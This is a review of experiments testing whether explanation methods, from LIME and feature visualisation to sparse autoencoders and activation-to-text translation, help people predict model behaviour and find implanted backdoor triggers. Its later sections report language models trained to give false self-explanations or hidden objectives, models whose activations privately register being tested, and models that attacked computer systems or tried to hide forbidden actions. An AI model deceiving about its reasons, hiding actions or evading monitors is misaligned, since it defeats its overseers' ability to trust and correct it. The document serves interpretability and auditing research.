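Most of the main experiments on whether explanations help people predict a network's behaviour or find its faults date from 2016 to 2023 and used image classifiers that are now old. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have improved the pictures and questioned one of the main tests.

### Finding wrong cues with LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately flawed classifier. They trained it on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

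"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a test in which 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students first saw the photographs and predictions without explanations, then with LIME's explanations.

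| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The classifier took its inputs from an early hidden layer of Inception, but LIME revealed its reliance on snow from the classifier's outputs alone. The study had no control group, and a second look at the same photographs might have helped some students even without LIME. The ten photographs included examples of the fault, and nearly half the students had suspected that snow was a factor before they saw any explanation.

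Two other experiments used the newsgroup classifier that relied on words from post headers. In the first, crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion chose between this classifier and one trained after many misleading words had been removed. The cleaned classifier was less accurate on held-out posts (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on separate web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Anyone choosing by accuracy on the posts would have picked the wrong classifier, but the workers were good at picking the right one from explanations of six posts. They did better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes influential words until the prediction changes.

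In the second experiment, workers marked words in LIME's explanations that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words and gave the new versions to other workers for two more rounds. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers never saw those pages and spent less than 11 minutes on each final classifier. The task suited people with no technical training because they could recognise an irrelevant word by its meaning.

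Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME without human judges, using simple text classifiers that relied on at most ten words per prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words the classifiers used. This is direct evidence that LIME's explanations are faithful, but only for models that were already understandable.

### Predicting how a hidden unit responds

Feature visualisation is meant to show what activates a unit, so researchers can test it by having people predict the unit's activation. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on hidden layers. It used channels of Inception V1 and the visualisation method of Olah and colleagues. For each channel, participants saw nine reference images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then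 predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more.

With feature visualisations as references, the ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time. With real photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they scored close to the 50% expected by chance. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 72% with visualisations and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants. Channels that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, so the pictures in publications may be more representative than critics had feared.

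Real photographs have an advantage as references in this test because the images participants are tested on are also real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to know how units behave on natural images. A more serious objection is that the test doesn't check whether optimised images separate a cause from its surroundings, such as a bird from its branch. A participant who wrongly thinks a unit responds to the branch may still pick the right photograph.

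In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how a change to an image affects a channel's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, covering part of one with a square where it reduced the activation most and part of the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knew that a channel responds to birds would choose the copy with the bird uncovered.

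| Reference images | Which photograph activates the channel more? | Which covered copy activates it more? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Feature visualisations | 82% | 67% |
| Real photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

The figures for covered copies come from groups of 50 crowd workers. The visualisations helped a little, but no more than real photographs did. Mixing the two didn't help further, and neither did blurring all but the most important area of the real photographs. Without any references, a person could score about 63% by always choosing the copy that left the main object visible. The two researchers who led the study scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

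A square of fixed size can't neatly cover a small or oddly shaped feature, which limits how well anyone could do. The result may also depend on how the pictures are made. Fel ran the same task with 174 people and three networks, including a vision transformer, and found that both the network and the type of visualisation significantly affected accuracy. One group saw no pictures, so the visualisation effect alone doesn't show that one type of picture is better than another.

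### More networks and harder choices

Inception V1 is small and old, and larger networks might have units that are easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine classifiers, each with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses.

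People scored about 80% for every classifier when they had real photographs as references. Feature visualisations were less helpful for every classifier the researchers tested them on. The researchers made none for transformers because no method was generally accepted. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret, and units in the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret than those in Inception V1. Visualisations worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial images than for the others, but photographs still worked much better.

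These scores came from the easiest possible questions, which paired one of the dataset's most strongly activating photographs with one of its weakest. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested two of the classifiers with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy with visualisations fell almost to chance, and accuracy with real references also dropped sharply. This fits Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about a unit's extremes and shows that the problem also affects people looking at ordinary trained units.

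*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects that people can solve this kind of task without understanding the unit. In one example, the weakly activating images show that the unit doesn't detect corn, which is enough to choose the right photograph even though it is hard to say what the unit does detect. The paper describes a control in which uninformative images replace the strongly activating references. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, people's scores should then fall to 50%.

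The objection casts more doubt on the scores than on the comparison between real photographs and visualisations. Borowski and colleagues also showed people a single strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones. Accuracy fell to 73% with a real photograph and about 64% with a visualisation, so the real photograph still helped more. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with covered copies, which used only strongly activating references.

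Newer visualisations are easier to recognise. In a 2025 study by Görgün and colleagues, 58 participants rated VITAL's pictures a better match than MACO's for a given word or for real images that activated the unit. Participants also described pictures without hints, as a user with an unfamiliar unit would have to. These tasks test whether people can tell what a picture shows, but not whether they can predict what the unit will do when part of a photograph changes.

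### Twelve implanted faults

Someone auditing a classifier usually wants to know what could make it fail. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 classifier and tested whether explanation methods could help find them. Each fault linked a trigger to a wrong label.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this type worked |
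|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

The researchers implanted the faults by training the network further on data in which a small share of images had a trigger and a wrong label. For each patch or style, they altered one in every 3,000 images. Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any image. The rest worked on only one class; for example, a strawberry made the network label a red wolf as a goose. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would reveal little.

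#### Attribution with the trigger in view

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradient-based SHAP. They gave each method images containing a patch trigger and measured how well its scores correlated with the patch's true position. They also ran an edge detector, which ignores the network. They used both the ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same faults.

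Only occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time and records the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. LIME and Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values by adding input features in random orders, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Kernel SHAP and gradient-based SHAP did not do better. Kernel SHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same kind of score, so the difference between them may come more from sampling error or default settings than from Shapley values themselves.

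The measure is strict: for a 64 × 64 pixel patch, which covers about 8% of a 224 × 224 image, a map that marked exactly half of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only about 0.69. A network might also need only the emoji's eyes and mouth, and then a faithful map would score lower for leaving out the rest of the face. Many of the maps may have been good enough for a person to notice the emoji, but no one tested this.

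#### Synthesis without the trigger

The second test covered nine methods that construct inputs or search for them. Four were forms of feature visualisation. The others included adversarial patches, which are small images optimised to cause a particular wrong answer wherever they appear. Casper and colleagues gave each method the wrong label that the trigger causes, but no images containing the trigger. For each fault, participants saw ten of a method's pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 people saw each method's pictures, and another 100 saw pictures from all nine methods together.

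No method led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. The best four were one form of feature visualisation aimed at the output unit for the wrong label, two kinds of adversarial patch made with an image generator, and a search method called SNAFUE. Feature visualisation with the Fourier parameterisation, which Olah and colleagues had used, had no convincing success. None of the nine methods reliably exposed the style triggers. Showing people all the pictures together gave the highest score, but it was not statistically significantly better than the best single method.

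Forced-choice tests can also make a method look more useful than it is. Casper and colleagues suspect that some pictures that looked like random noise happened to resemble the right option more than the wrong ones. An auditor of a real model also has no list of eight options and may not know which label is affected.

The two tests do not show whether attribution or synthesis works better, because a program scored the attribution maps by pixel position, while people judged the synthetic images by choosing from a list. The attribution methods also had a large advantage because every image they were given contained the trigger, which they could not have highlighted otherwise. The main advantage of the synthesis methods is that they could suggest a trigger the auditor had never seen.

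That advantage didn't come from visualising hidden units. Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each unit in the last hidden layer in turn, picked the ten units that most increased the score for the wrong label, and visualised those. These pictures helped people less than pictures of the output unit did. They think this is because the network usually detects a trigger with a combination of units, and because visualising several units adds irrelevant patterns. They did not visualise directions, which could have captured such combinations.

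SNAFUE, one of the four best methods, does read a hidden layer. It first generates adversarial patches, then compares the activations they produce in the last hidden layer with those produced by about 265,000 small natural images. It keeps the natural images whose activations match best and that change the output most. When Casper and colleagues added the true patch triggers to the collection, SNAFUE included the right one in its top ten for only two of the four faults.

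SNAFUE also found faults that no one had implanted. In a ResNet-18, for example, pictures of cats could make the network classify envelopes as "cartons", and pictures of young children could make it classify tandem bicycles as "tricycles". These examples matter because implanted triggers may be unusually easy to find. Training tends to link them especially strongly to their labels.

### Detecting faults that no one has described

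Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared the two families of methods on the same measure but did not include LIME or SHAP. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks that differed only in random seed, and collected 24 abnormal ones. They then tested whether a method's pictures of an abnormal network looked different from its pictures of the normal networks.

The score for one image is the average visual distance between the suspect network's picture and those of the normal networks, divided by the average distance among the normal networks' pictures. If these distances are 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1.2. A method detects an abnormal network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs is higher than every normal network's.

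Feature visualisation took part in the form of caricatures. A caricature is an image optimised to exaggerate the pattern of activations that a photograph produces in a hidden layer. The attribution methods included Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map from the activations of the last convolutional layer. All the methods detected the networks with obviously low accuracy, such as those trained on very noisy images. They did much worse on subtle faults:

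| Fault | Networks | Caricatures | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted trigger | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Class number printed on some or all training images | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Faces blurred in the training data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from the training data | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures detected all six networks with implanted triggers, even though the photographs did not contain the triggers. This is the best evidence in these experiments that hidden layers can reveal a fault before anyone has an example of it. With two other measures of visual distance, caricatures still detected five or six networks, while the count for guided backpropagation ranged from one to five.

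This detection method requires a set of comparable normal networks, which an auditor may not have. Three of the six faulty networks had triggers in 30% to 50% of their training images, so they were fairly easy to detect. A high score shows only that a network is unusual and doesn't identify the trigger. Denain and Steinhardt designed the test to be easy, so they give more weight to the failures than to the successes.

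The ranking changed when the task was to identify which images set off the abnormal behaviour. Given a mix of images with and without the trigger, the attribution methods nearly always gave higher scores to those with it. Caricatures of most layers did little better than chance, although those of the latest layer did well for most triggers. The attribution methods were therefore better when examples of the fault were available, but caricatures were better at detecting a fault without them.

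Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied spurious cues, which appear alongside a label in the training data but have no real connection to it. They trained some networks on X-rays and dog photographs so that a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background determined one label, and trained normal networks that did not rely on these cues. They tested four gradient-based attribution methods, but not LIME or SHAP.

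The heat maps usually highlighted the hospital tag when a faulty network relied on it, but they also highlighted it for normal networks. For the dog classifiers, Adebayo and colleagues compared each gradient map with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The average similarity was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one, so a user could easily conclude, wrongly, that the normal network relied on the tag. LIME might avoid this error, because greying out the tag should barely change the output of a network that doesn't use it. None of the four methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

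*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable. It proposes a way to compare any type of explanation on this problem and argues that some may be able to detect unknown cues.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 without explanations. Among people who hadn't been warned about spurious cues, it fell to 3 with each of three types of explanation, so the explanations made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the classifier.

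Among people who had been warned, the median reached 2 only with TCAV. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a direction in a hidden layer, but the user first has to supply examples of the concept that the direction stands for. Here, the concept was the suspected cue itself.

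## Tests on language models: what internal access adds

An image classifier returns one of a fixed set of labels, but a language model returns text, which may differ each time someone sends the same prompt. LIME and SHAP therefore need a way to turn the text into a number before they can score anything. A language model can also describe its own reasons for an answer, so methods that read hidden layers have to give an auditor more information than the auditor could get by asking the model.

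### Scores for parts of a prompt

LIME and Kernel SHAP work without changes if the number to explain is the probability of a single next word, such as "yes". Longer answers must first be converted to a number. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) divides a prompt into words, sentences or concepts, runs the model on subsets of these parts, and measures how closely each answer's embedding resembles that of the answer to the full prompt. A sentence gets a high score if the answers resemble the original more closely when it is included. The scores depend heavily on this measure of resemblance. A letter that approves a loan and one that refuses it may use nearly the same words, and a sentence that decided the outcome could then get a low score.

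Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely ones, so SHAP scores may no longer add up to the output. Suppose a prompt has two parts, p and q. The Shapley formula uses the result for p alone twice, once to find what p adds to an empty prompt and once to find what q adds to p. The two uses have opposite signs and should cancel in the total, but if the resemblance is 0.8 the first time and 0.6 the second, they leave an error of 0.1. A part with no real effect will also tend to get a small nonzero score.

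Naudot and colleagues make the scores add up by storing the result for each subset and reusing it. With ten parts, this also cuts the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024. But a stored result may still come from a single random answer, so repeating the whole calculation can change the scores even though they add up each time. Averaging several answers for each subset reduces this noise but takes more runs.

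Removing one part at a time takes far fewer runs, only 11 for ten parts. But if an answer depends on two parts together, each part gets full credit for it. Another shortcut computes Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring parts and keeps the rest of the prompt in place. Its scores may not add up either, and it can give different scores to two parts that contribute equally. All these versions delete text, so they can produce the broken sentences that LIME-LLM is designed to avoid by replacing words.

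### Why text is harder to optimise than pixels

Feature visualisation depends on changing the input in small steps. This works for images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, and the gradient predicts the effect of such a small change well. Words can't be changed gradually into other words. Gradient ascent can adjust a word's embedding, but the resulting list of numbers usually doesn't match any word.

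For example, suppose each embedding is a single number e, and a hidden unit's activation is 1 − (e − 1.5)². The only two words have embeddings of 1 and 3. At the first word the activation is 0.75, and ascent from there ends at 1.5, which is neither word's embedding. Switching to the second word would lower the activation to −1.25, even though the gradient at the first word, which is 1, implies a rise of 2. A program can use gradients to shortlist replacement words, but it has to run the model on each candidate. The search can also end in a string of unrelated words, much as plain ascent on an image often ends in noise.

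A language model can write the text instead. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on single units of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe what each unit responds to. A model given only these descriptions could write passages that activated the units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). This achieves the aim of feature visualisation without gradient ascent on the text, and the passages are readable because a language model wrote them.

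### Sparse autoencoders

Most researchers instead collected real texts that activate a unit, as others had done with photographs, and found that many units seemed to respond to unrelated things. A popular explanation, called superposition, was that language models represent more concepts than they have units. Researchers therefore began to look for directions in activation space rather than single units. Barez and colleagues recount that by mid-2024, sparse autoencoders could extract learned features from models with billions of weights.

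A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

s = ReLU(E h + b) and ĥ = D s + c

where E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are constants. Each number in s is the strength of one learned feature, and each column of D is that feature's direction. Training minimises

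|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ sᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction ĥ. The second, whose weight λ the researcher chooses, penalises using many features at once.

Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative, and represents three learned features with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Both units respond to more than one feature. If only A is present, h is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the autoencoder recovers A exactly. If A and B are present together, h is (0.5, 0.87), and the autoencoder gives strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. The method therefore works best when few features are active at a time.

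Learned features come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts that activate it most and having a person or another language model describe what they have in common. As with photographs, the texts may share something that accompanies whatever activates the feature but doesn't itself activate it.

A convincing label also doesn't show that the model has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders and attribution methods can both produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against explicit alternative accounts of what the network computes.

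By late 2026, some researchers were studying single units again. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of unit activations in Qwen's expert layers on every run, and the model's loss, the error that training reduces, rose by only 2.9%. Their descriptions of the units predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would activate in a passage when the alternative was random text.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what units contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One unit in a Llama model is active for questions about a password-cracking program and questions about the fourth Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but the unit contributes the name "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper.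 Feature visualisation would miss this connection because it ignores everything after the unit.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was also the wrong explanation for the confusing units in Inception V1. When the network's design was improved but its size and training data stayed the same, Cammarata found that at least 99% of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret. This conflicts with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that units in newer designs were slightly harder to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Zimmermann and colleagues' prediction test would be a good way to check it.

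### Pando: predicting a hidden rule

A readable description of a unit or learned feature may not help anyone predict what the model will do. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* by training 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, to follow hidden rules.

Each copy answered one kind of question: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request broke a policy. Every input had ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and condition. Each copy's rule for answering was a decision tree that tested one to four of those fields. For example, one copy's rule was to buy the car if it was used. A third of the copies learned to give the true reason after each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, based on fields that the rule ignored. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

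For each model, an AI agent saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers and had to predict its answers to 90 others. One language model, GPT-5.1, wrote down a likely rule, and another, GPT-4.1, applied it. Some agents also received one further source of information about the same ten inputs:

- Self-explanation: the researchers began a reply with the model's answer and "because", and the model continued it.
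- Gradients: each field's score measured how strongly the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" responded to small changes in the embeddings of that field's words.
- RelP (relevance patching): this also scored fields, but changed the backward pass using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.
- Logit lens: this translated each layer's activations into word predictions, as if that layer were the last.
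- Sparse autoencoder: this listed the labels of the learned features that gradients ranked as most important.
- Circuit tracing: this produced a graph of how learned features influenced one another and the answer.

Zhong and colleagues tested neither LIME nor SHAP. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three question types and four rule sizes. The margin of error is about ±2 percentage points.

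| Information besides the ten examples | No self-explanation | Faithful self-explanation | False self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Self-explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When models had learned to explain themselves faithfully, asking them for explanations improved predictions more than any white-box method did, though only slightly more than RelP. When they had learned to give false reasons, asking them made predictions worse overall. Gradients and RelP improved predictions by 2.6 to 4.7 points in the models without faithful self-explanations. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three groups.

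RelP helped more when agents had less evidence. With three examples instead of ten, it added about 10 points in the models without faithful self-explanations. It also helped agents identify the right fields more than it helped them predict answers. Zhong and colleagues scored the choice of fields with F1, which penalises both missing and irrelevant fields. In the models without self-explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Knowing the fields isn't enough to predict every answer, because a tree that uses three fields contains seven tests, and each numerical test has its own threshold.

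Part of the benefit may come from agents making poor use of the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that matched the ten answers, and predicted by majority vote. Without access to the model's internals, the program scored 77.1% where models gave no self-explanation and 78.5% where they gave false ones, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for RelP. However, the program had an advantage over the agents because its designers knew the rules were decision trees.

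### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on the benefit of any white-box tool. Let D be the examples, V the model's self-explanation, W the tool's result, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the information in brackets, and the prediction always has access to X. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

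The quantity I is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's result reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the self-explanation and the new input. If I is zero, even someone who interprets the tool's result perfectly learns nothing more about the answer from it.

The proof is based on how much new evidence changes a probability. Suppose the chance of "yes" is 0.6 without the tool, so guessing "yes" is right 60% of the time. The tool raises the chance to 0.9 half the time and lowers it to 0.3 the other half. The best guesses are then right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% on average. This gain of 0.2 is smaller than the average change in probability, which is 0.3. Pinsker's inequality limits that average change to the square root of half the information the tool provides. The information here is about 0.205 in natural units, so the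 limit is √0.1025, or about 0.32.

A tool can also provide information without improving the best guess. If it moves the chance of "yes" from 0.9 to either 0.85 or 0.95, the best guess is still "yes".

The theorem explains why a model's ability to describe itself matters so much, since a tool can add little to a self-explanation that states the whole rule. But the theorem applies to ideal predictors, which the agents in the experiment were not. The program that generated random trees did better than the agents using only the same examples. A gain for RelP over those agents therefore doesn't prove that RelP supplied information missing from the examples. The white-box agents also never saw the self-explanations, so the main results don't show what a tool adds to a faithful self-explanation.

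### Internal access, input scores

The two tools that helped were attribution methods. They used the model's internals to compute one score per field, which is the kind of result LIME and SHAP give. The tools that described hidden layers did not help.

Zhong and colleagues examined the scores for the car models to find out why. Whether a rule used a field accounted for 55.5% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19.0% in the gradients, and at most 2.3% in the results of the other tools in this analysis. Those other tools' results mostly depended on which field was involved or on unrelated factors. For example, labels selected by one sparse autoencoder method mentioned a car's condition about 123 times on average when the rule used it and 110 times when it didn't. The model evidently represents the condition of a car it is reading about, whether or not the condition affects its decision.

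RelP's scores were far from perfect. For one car, with the model that approved only used cars, RelP gave condition the highest score, 7.85, but gave price 6.82 even though price had no part in the rule. RelP still did better than plain gradients, although its rules can violate implementation invariance, which gradients satisfy.

The experiment doesn't show that LIME or SHAP would have failed. Both need the model's answers to altered inputs, and agents in this test had only ten randomly chosen examples. An agent allowed more queries could change "used" to "new" and see whether the answer changed. Zhong and colleagues identified the fields each model used in a similar way. They varied each field 10,000 times while keeping the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time. Outputs alone were therefore enough to find the fields, given enough queries,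 but gradients required no extra queries.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their test used one small model, artificial rules and clearly named fields. They argue that methods which fail in such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in harder ones. This is reasonable for gradients, but the conditions may have been less favourable for sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were built for the model as it was before it learned the rules, so their features may not have been able to represent what changed well. Mixing general text into the training made no clear difference, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

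Zhong and colleagues also tested whether using the tools better would improve the results. An AI research agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 versions of the auditing agent. The best version improved on RelP by only one or two points, and the research agent found no useful new source of information inside the models.

### Audits in which internal access helped

Most auditors of language models care more about whether a model has a hidden aim than about which field determined an answer. Internal access has looked more useful for detecting hidden aims.

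In a 2025 exercise, teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had secretly trained into a language model. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25*, the team that could only send prompts through the usual interface failed. Another team had no access to sparse autoencoders but could search the training data and control how replies began. It found the objective by starting a reply as if it were the model's private notes about what not to mention. A later comparison of eight techniques rated sparse autoencoders and training-data analysis most effective, but the people who made it already knew the objective. The failed team lacked the training data as well as access to the model's internals, so its failure doesn't show how much internal access alone would have added.

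A newer method translates activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the second learns to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activations. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed without access to that model's training data. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

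These descriptions read much more naturally than a list of learned features, which makes it easier to trust them too much. The training doesn't reward them for being faithful or understandable to people, so the second model could learn to rebuild activations from wording that a person would interpret differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt and observing the effect, which is also how LIME and SHAP gather evidence.

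Single units can help as well. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each unit of a model that had learned a hidden behaviour with the same unit before that training. The differences helped an auditor find the behaviour. Like Denain and Steinhardt's caricatures, this comparison needs a normal model for reference. Shone and Dunlap also used units to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

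Zhong and colleagues object to audits that don't limit how often investigators can question the model. In these audits, a white-box tool may get credit for revealing hidden behaviour that better questions would also have revealed. They also cite work showing that agents may still fail to draw the right conclusion when a tool gives them useful evidence.

### From full explanation to monitoring

Developers have begun to judge work on model internals by how useful it is. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) explained that a team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly at a full account of how neural networks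 work, but now gives priority to research that could improve safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months.

One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In terms of Zhong and colleagues' theorem, a less informative self-explanation leaves more room for a white-box tool to help, though it doesn't guarantee that any existing tool will.

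Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which they can't read directly from a score for each part of the prompt.

Lindsey thinks a complete account of a model's mechanisms is hard to achieve, but that translating activations into text is more tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in some of the monitors it runs on its deployed models, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
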